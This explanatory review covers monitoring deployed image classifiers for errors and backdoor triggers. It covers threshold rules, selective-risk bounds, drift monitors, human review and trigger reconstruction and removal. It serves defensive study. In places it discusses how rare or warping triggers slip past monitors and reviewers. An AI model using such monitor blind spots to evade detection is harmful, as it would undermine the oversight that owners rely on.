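*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Its audit checks training labels before the classifier is trained, so its results are not detection rates for a deployed monitor. The attack it studies, FLIP, plants a backdoor by relabeling 1,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images without changing the images themselves.

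One of their scores, the prototype margin, uses features from DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels. It measures how much more an image resembles the average image of some other class than the average image of the class on its label. They applied four threshold rules to this score. Otsu's rule splits the scores into two groups that differ as much as possible, and needs no labels. The last two rules take a quantile of the scores of 1,000 images whose labels the owner trusts. The precision figures follow from the published counts:

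| Rule | Truck → deer: flagged | Wrong labels caught | Precision | Dog → cat: flagged | Wrong labels caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut at 0.5 | 61 | 4.1% | 100% | 3 | 0.2% | 100% |
| Otsu's rule | 1,405 | 88.3% | 94% | 1,630 | 70.8% | 65% |
| Trusted set, 2% false alarms | 2,457 | 98.5% | 60% | 1,838 | 74.4% | 61% |
| Trusted set, 5% false alarms | 3,661 | 99.3% | 41% | 3,607 | 92.2% | 38% |

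The AUROC of this score for the truck-to-deer attack is 0.996, whichever threshold rule the owner picks. The fixed cut of 0.5 fails because a prototype margin of 0.5 is very rare. That cut suits another score Dey and Islam tested, the share of an image's nearest neighbours with a different label, where 0.5 means half of them have a different label. With that score, the same cut caught 91.3% of the wrong labels.

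Otsu's rule does well here because the wrong labels form a sizeable second group, 3% of the data. If only one input in 100,000 contained a trigger, the second group would be too small to see, and the rule would probably split the clean inputs in two.

The audit also shows that a method with a higher AUROC can give a worse result. For the dog-to-cat attack, Confident Learning, an established method for finding wrong labels, had an AUROC of 0.959, against 0.951 for a variant of the prototype score. For each method, Dey and Islam deleted the 2,728 images it ranked most suspicious and retrained the classifier. The attack then succeeded on 67% of triggered images with Confident Learning and on 26% with the prototype variant. They explain that the AUROC mostly reflects the many images that are easy to rank, while only the images at the top of the ranking are deleted.

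### A guaranteed error rate among accepted predictions

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, let the owner name a selective risk, such as 1%, and search for a threshold that keeps to it. Their method needs a labelled sample from the same source as the future inputs, and works as follows:

1. Sort the *n* labelled examples by confidence and try a threshold in the middle.
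2. Count the accepted examples, *m*, and the errors among them, *k*. Compute an upper bound *b* on the true error rate.
3. If *b* is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more predictions. Otherwise, raise it.
4. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time.

The bound is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}b^j(1-b)^{m-j}=\frac{\delta}{\lceil\log_2 n\rceil}$$

The left side is the chance of seeing *k* or fewer errors if the true rate were *b*. The owner accepts a total chance δ that the guarantee fails, and the division splits this chance among the steps of the search. With one threshold, no errors among 300 accepted predictions and δ = 5%, the bound is 1%.

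Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images to set thresholds for a network with 93.5% accuracy and about 5,000 others to test them, with δ = 0.1%:

| Target | Coverage on test images | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |

Few owners can set aside 5,000 labels. In 2026, Gogulapati applied the same kind of bound with smaller samples and a target error rate of 5%. With entropy as the score, the system could accept 70.8% of test images with 250 labels, 80.6% with 500 and 84.8% with 1,000. The network and the score stayed the same, so the extra coverage came only from greater certainty about the error rate. Having few labels is a bigger problem when the score is weaker. With 250 labels and a score based on feature distance, no threshold could guarantee the 5% target, so the system would have had to reject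 every prediction.

His guarantee was also conservative. With 1,000 labels, the error rate among accepted test images was 2.05%, well below the 5% allowed. In the labelled sample, the chosen threshold accepted 846 images with 15 errors, or 1.8%, but the bound was 4.0% because it had to hold for 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size at once. For a single rule chosen in advance, it would have been about 2.7%. An owner who chooses one score before looking at the labels can therefore get a tighter bound from the same number of labels.

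The same calculation applies to a monitor that gives only a verdict. In the replication, SelfChecker accepted 8,510 predictions, of which 704 were wrong, so its owner could be 95% confident that the selective risk on similar images is below about 8.8%.

A guarantee on selective risk does not protect against a rare trigger. If one input in 100,000 carries a trigger and the system accepts all such inputs, selective risk rises by only about 0.001 percentage points, so a 1% guarantee can hold even when every attack succeeds.

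### The cost of a miss and the cost of a review

The cost rule compares the expected cost of accepting a prediction with that of a review. If *q* is the probability that the prediction is wrong, accepting it costs *q* times the cost of a miss on average. The monitor should therefore raise an alarm when

$$q>\frac{\text{cost of a review}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

If a review costs £1 and a miss costs £50, the monitor should flag every prediction with more than a 2% chance of being wrong. This rule assumes that the reviewer always finds the right answer and that the probabilities are accurate, but softmax probabilities often are not. With an overconfident network such as Gogulapati's, a threshold at 98% confidence would accept many predictions that should be reviewed.

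For a monitor with a fixed verdict, the counts show whether it is worth using. SelfChecker raised 1,490 alarms on 10,000 predictions and caught 1,251 errors. Reviewing those alarms is worthwhile if a miss costs more than about 1.2 times as much as a review (1,490/1,251). The 8,510 predictions it accepted included 704 errors, so reviewing everything is cheaper than trusting the monitor if a miss costs more than about 12 times as much as a review (8,510/704). At £1 a review and £50 a miss, the 1,490 reviews and 704 missed errors would cost £36,690, while reviewing all 10,000 predictions would cost £10,000.

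These limits are 1 divided by the precision and 1 divided by the selective risk, so both rise as failures become rarer. With 100 errors in 10,000 predictions, SelfChecker is worth using if a miss costs between 5.6 and 268 times as much as a review. For the monitor for triggers, with one trigger in 100,000 inputs, the range is from about 1,050 to about two million. A thousand false alarms per trigger may be acceptable in a system that guards a vault, but would be far too many in an app that sorts holiday photographs.

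Many owners cannot quantify the harm of a miss. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of disengaging a car's autopilot, and for this reason they prefer to set a target error rate.

### When the inputs change

The owner calibrates the threshold on old inputs, so the false-alarm rate can change when new inputs differ. Suppose the scores of clean inputs follow a normal distribution and the threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. If a new camera raises every score by one standard deviation, the rate rises to 9.2%. If it lowers every score by the same amount, the rate falls to 0.04%, and the detection rate falls too. The owner will soon notice the extra alarms, but may mistake a drop in alarms for a good sign.

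Duarte and colleagues tested Sem-Detect on reviews from language models absent from its training data. The share of AI-written reviews it recognised fell from 91% to 67%, and to 65% when the instructions given to those models also changed. Its precision rose from 93% to 97% and 96% respectively, so someone who checked only the reviews it labelled AI-written would have concluded that it had improved.

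Detection also collapsed when Chapagai and colleagues applied one hospital's threshold for oedema on chest radiographs at another hospital. The statistical guarantees don't apply here, since they all assume that old and new inputs come from the same source. Gogulapati adds that accuracy can change even between test sets that researchers collected in nominally the same way.

### Noticing a fall in accuracy without labels

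An owner can also monitor whole batches of inputs for signs that the classifier has become less accurate. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) explains that a drop in accuracy can't be computed directly without labels for the new data, so researchers have compared the distributions of old and new data. But many changes in distribution are harmless. For example, a shop may install brighter lights that alter every photograph without changing any predictions.

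Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, try to ignore such harmless changes by measuring disagreement. Their method, D3M, gives the classifier a last layer that produces a range of plausible logits for each input instead of a single set. Drawing from this range gives many slightly different sets of predictions for the same batch. For a batch of *m* inputs and *K* draws, D3M records the largest share of predictions that differ from the classifier's usual answers *ȳ*:

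$$\phi=\max_{k\le K}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i^{(k)}\neq\bar y_i]$$

If three draws differ from the usual answers on 3%, 6% and 4% of a batch, φ is 6%, the largest of the three. Before deployment, D3M computes φ for many batches of familiar inputs. In use, it raises an alarm if a new batch's φ is in the top 5% of those values. The owner can change this share, α.

If the inputs haven't changed, each check has a false-alarm rate of about α. With α at 5%, an owner who checks every day should expect about 18 false alarms a year. The proof that D3M catches harmful changes and ignores harmless ones depends on assumptions about the change and the true labels. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on heart-disease records, photographs, tissue slides and hospital admissions. They report few false alarms under harmless changes and detection rates competitive with those of earlier methods.

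All of D3M's draws share the same features and differ only in the last layer. If a change makes those features resemble the wrong class, every draw may give the same wrong answer, and φ stays low. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the draws mostly agree and add randomness to make them differ more.

### Why a few labels are still necessary

Two factories could send identical photographs to the same classifier of faulty parts, while only one factory's inspectors count hairline scratches as faults. The inputs, logits and answers would be the same in both factories, but the accuracy would differ, and no calculation on unlabelled photographs could show where it was lower. Label-free methods therefore assume some relationship between error and confidence or disagreement, and only labels can test that assumption.

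Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, make this objection to purely unlabelled monitors, whose assumptions about calibration they call difficult to validate. Their own method, PPRM, combines many unlabelled inputs with a few labelled ones. A second model, which may be a large language model, supplies provisional labels *ỹ*. For *N* unlabelled and *n* labelled inputs, PPRM estimates the error rate as

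$$\hat R=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell(f(\tilde x_j),\tilde y_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell(f(x_i),y_i)-\eta\,\ell(f(x_i),\tilde y_i)\big]$$

Here ℓ is 1 if the classifier *f* disagrees with the label and 0 if it agrees, and η sets how much the estimate relies on the provisional labels. Suppose η is 1 and the classifier disagrees with the provisional labels on 8% of 1,000 unlabelled inputs. On 50 labelled inputs, it disagrees with 12% of the true labels and 6% of the provisional ones. The provisional labels evidently miss some errors, so PPRM adds the difference of 6 percentage points to the 8% and estimates an error rate of 14%.

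The estimate is correct on average even if the second model is bad, because the labelled inputs measure that model's bias. A good second model reduces the random variation in the estimate, so the owner can detect a problem sooner with the same number of labels. Using the classifier as its own second model would be no better than a simple count of errors, because the two sets of predictions would be identical.

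PPRM raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original rate plus a tolerance. The owner can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to, say, 5%, however long monitoring lasts. This is a much stronger guarantee than D3M's, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% per check. It also requires no assumptions about the second model or the kind of change, only that the labelled inputs are a random sample of each batch.

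The average error rate since deployment reacts slowly to change. Suppose the error rate is 5% for 100 days, then jumps to 25%, and the tolerance is five points. The average takes another 34 days to pass 10%, even if the owner knows every error rate exactly. The guarantee limits only false alarms, not this delay.

### Running an error monitor and a trigger monitor together

An owner who fears both ordinary errors and triggers may run two monitors and act if either raises an alarm. If their alarms are independent, the combined rates are

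$$f=1-(1-f_1)(1-f_2),\qquad d=1-(1-d_1)(1-d_2)$$

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the two monitors' detection rates for the same kind of failure. The table combines SelfChecker's measured rates with the invented trigger monitor from above. It assumes that SelfChecker treats a triggered input like any correct prediction, and that the trigger monitor treats an ordinary error like any clean input:

| Share that raises an alarm | SelfChecker | Trigger monitor | Either |
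|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 64.0% | 1.0% | 64.4% |
| Triggered inputs | 3.0% | 95.0% | 95.1% |
| Clean inputs with correct predictions | 3.0% | 1.0% | 3.9% |

Combining the two monitors almost adds their false-alarm rates together but does not raise either detection rate much, because each monitor detects failures that the other was not built to detect. With 100 ordinary errors in 10,000 predictions, the combination raises about 390 false alarms instead of 294, and the precision for ordinary errors falls from 17.9% to 14.2%. If one input in 100,000 carries a trigger, the combination raises about 960 additional false alarms for each triggered input.

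Real monitors are seldom independent. If both flag the same odd but harmless pictures, the combined false-alarm rate can be as low as the higher of the two rates, 3.0%. If they never flag the same clean picture, it is the sum, 4.0%. Detection may also improve more than the table shows, since a conflict between layers can reveal a trigger as well as an error. Requiring both monitors to flag an input would cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.03%, but would catch only about 3% of triggers.

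To keep the combined false-alarm rate below 1%, the owner can allow each monitor 0.5%, which works whether or not their alarms are independent. An unequal split, such as 0.9% for errors and 0.1% for triggers, also works. With labelled clean inputs, the owner can do better by running both monitors on them, measuring the share of correct predictions on which either raises an alarm, and loosening the thresholds until that share reaches 1%. The owner then needs a fresh sample to confirm the rate, because the thresholds were fitted to the first one.

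## What must people still check by hand, and how can that work be reduced?

Software can hold back a suspicious prediction, but a person still has to find the true label, work out why the classifier failed and decide what to change. Grouping failures that share a cause reduces this work, because people then need to look at only a few examples from each group. In 2020 tests on six image networks, a grouping tool called HUDD reduced the number of images to inspect to between 1.5% and 23% of the failing images. For systems that can't wait for a person, a 2026 method called FIRE corrects the network's features while the network processes a triggered input. By the tenth triggered input, it gave the right label about 73% of the time on small colour photographs. Its tests did not measure how often it changes a right label to a wrong one when a monitor mistakenly flags a clean input.

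### The path of an alarm

Suppose a classifier in a factory labels photographs of metal parts "sound" or "cracked", and a monitor raises an alarm on a part that the classifier labelled "sound". A sensible system would then go through these steps:

| Step | Who does it | In the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the prediction | Software | The part does not go to packing |
| Take a safe action | Software, following a rule that people chose beforehand | The part goes to a side tray |
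| Find the true label | A person | An inspector sees a crack |
| Record the verdict | Software, once the person has entered it | The system stores the photograph and the label |
| Look for the cause | People, with software that groups similar failures | Engineers notice that a new lamp hides fine cracks |
| Change the system | People | Engineers replace the lamp or retrain the classifier, then test it again |

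The record should also include the prediction, the monitor's score, the camera and the model version, because engineers may need any of these to find the cause.

Inspectors should also check a small random sample of the parts that caused no alarm. If they see only flagged parts, they can count the false alarms but not the cracks the monitor missed.

### An alarm does not name its cause

When an inspector confirms that a prediction was wrong, it may still be unclear whether an ordinary error or a backdoor trigger caused it. The monitor's score seldom distinguishes the two, since either can cause a conflict between a network's layers. The safe action is the same in both cases, but the repair differs. More training images may fix an ordinary error, whereas a trigger requires engineers to remove the backdoor and find out who is using it.

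A person can look for a mark that appears on several misclassified images with the same wrong label and test it as SentiNet does, by pasting it onto clean images. If those images get the same label, the mark is a trigger. That doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor, because clean models have natural triggers. To establish that, engineers need other evidence, such as where the model came from and who sent the inputs.

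Some triggers leave no mark to cut out. *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) shows a photograph with a warping trigger that people can hardly tell from the original. If the classifier mislabeled that photograph, a reviewer would probably record an ordinary error.

### Finding confused classes without labels

Engineers can look for some systematic errors before anyone has reviewed an alarm. DeepInspect, the tool of Tian and colleagues, runs unlabelled inputs through the classifier and sorts them by predicted class. For each class, it records how often each neuron's output exceeds 0.5. It then measures the distance between every two classes *a* and *b*:

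$$\Delta(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_i\big(P(N_i\mid a)-P(N_i\mid b)\big)^2}$$

Here *P*(*N*ᵢ | *a*) is the share of inputs in class *a* that activate neuron *i*. Suppose three neurons respond to 90%, 20% and 40% of the cats, to 80%, 30% and 40% of the dogs, and to 10%, 90% and 70% of the trucks. The distance is 0.14 between cats and dogs and 1.10 between cats and trucks, so the classifier is more likely to confuse cats with dogs than with trucks. DeepInspect reports a pair if its distance is more than one standard deviation below the average.

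To find biases, it takes a third class and measures its distances *d*₁ and *d*₂ from the two classes. The bias is the gap between these distances as a share of their sum:

$$\frac{|d_1-d_2|}{d_1+d_2}$$

If "baby" is a distance of 2 from "woman" and 6 from "man", the bias is 0.5. This kind of bias explains why the network often labelled a man holding a baby as a woman.

Tian and colleagues checked the reported confusions against labelled test images. They counted a pair as truly confused if its error rate was more than one standard deviation above the average. COCO is a set of everyday scenes with several labels each, where a typical confusion is to report a computer mouse next to a keyboard when there is none:

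| Images | Pairs reported | Truly confused | Precision | Share of all confused pairs found | Precision among the closest 1% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 394 | 138 | 35% | 78% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 790 | 206 | 26% | 72% | 80% |
| ImageNet | 73,971 | 4,014 | 5% | 62% | 21% |

On COCO, an engineer could find most of the confused pairs by checking the 394 reported ones, about an eighth of all 3,160 pairs. On ImageNet, the list is too long to check and almost all of it is wrong. Even among the closest 1% of ImageNet pairs, simply comparing the last layer's weights for each class gave better precision, at 32%. The average precision of 72.6% in the paper's abstract matches the five-model average for the closest 1% of pairs, so it does not describe the full lists.

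DeepInspect can also miss the worst confusions because it relies on predicted labels. If a classifier labeled every cello a violin, the "cello" group would be empty, leaving nothing to compare. It also cannot find a group that has no label of its own, such as dogs in cars.

### Grouping failures by heatmap

Once reviewers have confirmed several errors, software can sort them by probable cause. Engineers can start with heatmaps of the evidence behind each answer, but *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) points out that those who use only heatmaps may have to look at every failing image to find all the causes.

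HUDD, which *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) introduced, compares the heatmaps automatically:

1. For each failing image, it works backwards from the answer and gives every neuron in every layer a share of the credit.
2. In each layer, it measures the distance between the credits for every two images, neuron by neuron.
3. It starts with each image as its own group and keeps merging the groups that fit together best. It stops when having more groups would no longer make them much tighter.
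4. It keeps the layer with the tightest groups, and engineers look at a few images from each.

One test network classified gaze direction from images of eyes. In two groups of its errors, the pupil was barely visible, and in two others the gaze was close to the boundary between two directions. A fifth group contained eyes looking straight ahead, a direction missing from the list of classes. The network had given these eyes different wrong labels, so sorting the errors by label would have split up this group. More training images could help with the boundary cases, but the engineers had to add a class for the fifth group.

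The table assumes that an engineer looks at five images per group. The last column applies to networks whose test images came from a simulator, which allowed an automatic check for a plausible cause:

| Task | Failing images | Groups | Share to inspect | Groups with a plausible cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 1.5% | 13 of 15 |
| Open or closed eyes | 506 | 14 | 13.8% | 8 of 14 |
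| Head position | 1,580 | 17 | 5.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Points on a face | 1,554 | 71 | 22.8% | – |
| Eyeglasses | 838 | 14 | 8.4% | – |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 4.3% | – |

(The study gives 16 groups for gaze direction in one place and 15 in another.)

A group passed the check if its images were alike in some property that could cause errors and the average of that property was close to a risky value. The second condition is easy to meet. For gaze direction, the average had to be within 11.25 degrees of a boundary, and the boundaries are 45 degrees apart, so half of all possible angles qualify. However, when the developers looked at the groups that failed the check, they found a common feature there too, such as visible teeth, which never appeared in the training images.

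The savings are also an estimate, because nobody timed engineers at work or tested whether five images are enough to recognise a cause.

HUDD can also choose new images to label for retraining by picking those whose heatmaps resemble known failures. Retraining on these images raised accuracy on traffic signs from 81.7% to 93.0%, compared with 92.7% when the same number of images were labelled without HUDD's selection. For five of the six networks, most of the improvement came from the additional labelled images, and HUDD's selection added between 0.3 and 2.1 percentage points.

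### Describing a group in words

An engineer still has to guess what the images in a group have in common. Slice discovery is meant to describe what they share. A slice is a group of inputs that share some property, such as showing dogs in cars, and on which the classifier does unusually badly. Domino (2022) uses a network that places images and phrases in the same feature space. It looks for clusters with many errors and then for the phrase closest to each cluster.

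A description such as "a dog in a car" is easier to test than a set of photographs, because the engineer can collect new pictures of dogs in cars, label them and measure the error rate.

This test matters because some groups will have high error rates by chance. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of its inputs wrong, and software divides 4,000 of them at random into 200 groups of 20. About three of these groups would have an error rate of 20% or more, even though the inputs within each group have nothing in common.

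### From a few attack samples to the trigger

If reviewers suspect a trigger, they can try to reconstruct it. BEAGLE, a method by Cheng and colleagues, separates each triggered image into a clean image and a trigger. It needs the model, about ten triggered images, 100 clean ones and an image generator. It also needs the true class of the triggered images, which a person normally has to supply.

For a patch or a blended pattern, the separation reverses the formula that adds the trigger:

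$$x=\frac{\hat x-m\odot p}{1-m}$$

Suppose that at some pixel the trigger *p* is 0.9, the mask *m* is 0.3 and the triggered image *x̂* is 0.62. The clean value was then (*x̂* − *mp*)/(1 − *m*) = (0.62 − 0.27)/0.7 = 0.5. Where the mask is 1, the trigger has completely replaced the pixel and the formula divides by zero, so the image generator must fill in a plausible value.

BEAGLE starts with a rough guess of *p* and *m* and improves it in a loop. It removes the guessed trigger, uses the generator to turn the remainder into a realistic picture, and compares that picture with the triggered image to get a better trigger. The loop also adjusts the clean picture and the trigger until the model gives the picture its true label and other images carrying the trigger the target label. For warps and filters, BEAGLE describes each pixel of the triggered image as a weighted sum of the nine clean pixels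 at and around the same spot, plus a constant.

The model correctly classified all of the reconstructed clean images, compared with 38% of those from Februus, which cuts out the decisive region and repaints it. The reconstructed triggers worked on 96% of images, compared with 45% for those from Februus.

BEAGLE then groups the triggers by properties such as size, position and strength. Cheng and colleagues gave it 35 backdoored models, five for each of seven attacks. It formed 11 groups. Five attacks had one group each, and the other two had three each because they used three different trigger images.

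The groups help to find similar backdoors in other models. For each of five kinds of trigger, Cheng and colleagues mixed 20 backdoored models with 20 clean ones. Neural Cleanse, a scanner that searches for an unusually small patch, classified 88% of the models correctly when the trigger was a patch that worked on every class. Its accuracy on the other four triggers was 45% to 65%, while guessing would give 50%. Scanners adjusted to the properties of each group reached 88% to 98%. Pasting the reconstructed triggers onto images was less accurate, at 55% to 83%, because attackers use different patches on different models. The adjusted scanners still require someone to have caught an attack of the same kind before.

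Engineers can also use a reconstructed trigger to remove the backdoor. They add the trigger to clean images, keep the correct labels and retrain the model briefly. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, doing this with 1% of the original training data lowered the average attack success rate from 99.3% to 4.8%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 91.4% to 88.1%. Ordinary retraining on the same data left the success rate at 28.4%.

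### How reliable are the reviewers?

Heatmaps can show people what a network relied on, but people may not act on that information. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs with the model's predictions and heatmaps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

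Adebayo and colleagues deliberately introduced faults into some of the models. One model relied on a signal that happened to go with the right answer in its training pictures but had nothing to do with the dogs. With each kind of heatmap, most participants noticed that the highlighted area was not the one they expected, yet some still recommended the faulty model. Its median ratings for the three kinds of heatmap were 2, 2 and 3, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model.

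Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but mostly because its predictions were wrong. The heatmaps would have helped them little. In a separate test on birds and dogs, Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps for the same picture from two networks, one that had learned the picture's correct label and one that had learned a wrong label for it. The heatmaps had a similarity between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical.

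The results suggest that a heatmap next to each alarm won't help a reviewer much if they look mainly at the prediction, although the participants judged whole models rather than single alarms. It may be better to ask the reviewer for the true label before showing them the prediction.

Reviewers also become less accurate when most alarms are false, because people who keep finding nothing start to dismiss alarms without looking properly. Hospitals and security teams call this alarm fatigue. With the monitor that raises 1,050 false alarms for each trigger, a reviewer who spends one minute per alarm would need more than 17 hours to check those false alarms. If the monitor flags 95% of triggers and the tired reviewer recognises 70% of those, together they catch only 66.5% of triggers.

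An owner can measure this loss by adding known failures to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. Grouping similar alarms before review would shorten the queue, but reviewers could then miss a rare trigger in a large group of harmless pictures.

### When the system has to answer

A car must still obey a stop sign when its monitor flags a possible trigger, such as a sticker, on the sign. *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method for recovering the right label for flagged inputs. FIRE changes the features as they pass through the network, without altering the image or the network's weights, whereas AntidoteRT recovers the label by blacking out the trigger's pixels.

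The idea is that a trigger shifts the features of different pictures in roughly the same direction, so subtracting that shift should undo it. FIRE estimates the shift from the average features of the flagged inputs, of 100 clean images and of blurred, recoloured copies of the flagged inputs:

$$\hat b=\tfrac12(\mu_{\text{flagged}}-\mu_{\text{clean}})+\tfrac12(\mu_{\text{flagged}}-\mu_{\text{altered}}),\qquad \tilde h=h-\hat b$$

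The altered copies help because blurring tends to damage a trigger more than the object in the picture.

The right place to subtract depends on the attack. Ahlers and colleagues first tested the idea with 100 pairs of pictures, each with and without the trigger. Against a warp on CIFAR-10, subtracting the shift after the first layer gave the right label for only 13% of triggered pictures, but doing so further in gave 90%. An input-specific pattern needed the last of the five places they tried. With the best place for each attack, accuracy on triggered pictures came within one percentage point of accuracy on clean ones in 10 of 21 tests. (The paper says more than half.)

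In use, nobody knows the best place beforehand. FIRE tries them in order and outputs the first label that differs from the original. These are averages over seven attacks on one CIFAR-10 network, which classified about 90% of clean pictures correctly:

| Method | Triggered pictures with the right label | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | – |
| ZIP (purifies the whole picture) | 39% | about 1,400 ms |
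| ShrinkPad (shrinks the picture) | 59% | 3 ms |
| FIRE, first flagged picture | 22% | 12–17 ms |
| FIRE, tenth flagged picture | 73% | 12–17 ms |

FIRE does badly at first because it can't estimate a shared shift well from one picture. With a single flagged picture, its formula puts the corrected features halfway between the clean average and the altered copy's features, which removes much of the picture's own content. ShrinkPad beat FIRE on the first picture in 17 of the 21 tests, but by the tenth picture it did so in only two. An owner could therefore start with ShrinkPad and switch to FIRE later, although an attacker may need only one success.

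The method depends on a shift that many inputs share. Ordinary errors have no obvious shared shift, and the corrected labels SelfChecker suggested for them were little more accurate than guessing.

### What happens to clean inputs flagged by mistake

Suppose the monitor flags a clean stop sign that the classifier labeled correctly. FIRE outputs the first label it finds that differs from the original. Any different label is wrong here, so FIRE can only keep the correct label or replace it with a wrong one. Ahlers and colleagues did not report how often each happens.

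Triggered pictures were corrected less often when some of the flagged pictures were clean. When 10% of the flagged pictures were clean, the share of triggered pictures with the right label at the tenth position fell from 72.8% to 71.6%. When 20% were clean, it fell to 68.5%. The drop was largest for the warp, from 71.4% to 59.0%.

Those tests assume that at least 80% of alarms are true. With one trigger in 100,000 inputs and a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 99.9% of the flagged inputs would be clean. If these false alarms resembled other clean inputs, the difference between the flagged and clean averages would shrink to about a thousandth of the real shift, too little to correct a triggered picture. FIRE is better suited to a burst of attacks, or to a monitor that already has examples of the trigger and so raises few false alarms. Before switching it on, an owner should run it on labelled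 clean inputs that the monitor has flagged and count how many correct answers it changes.
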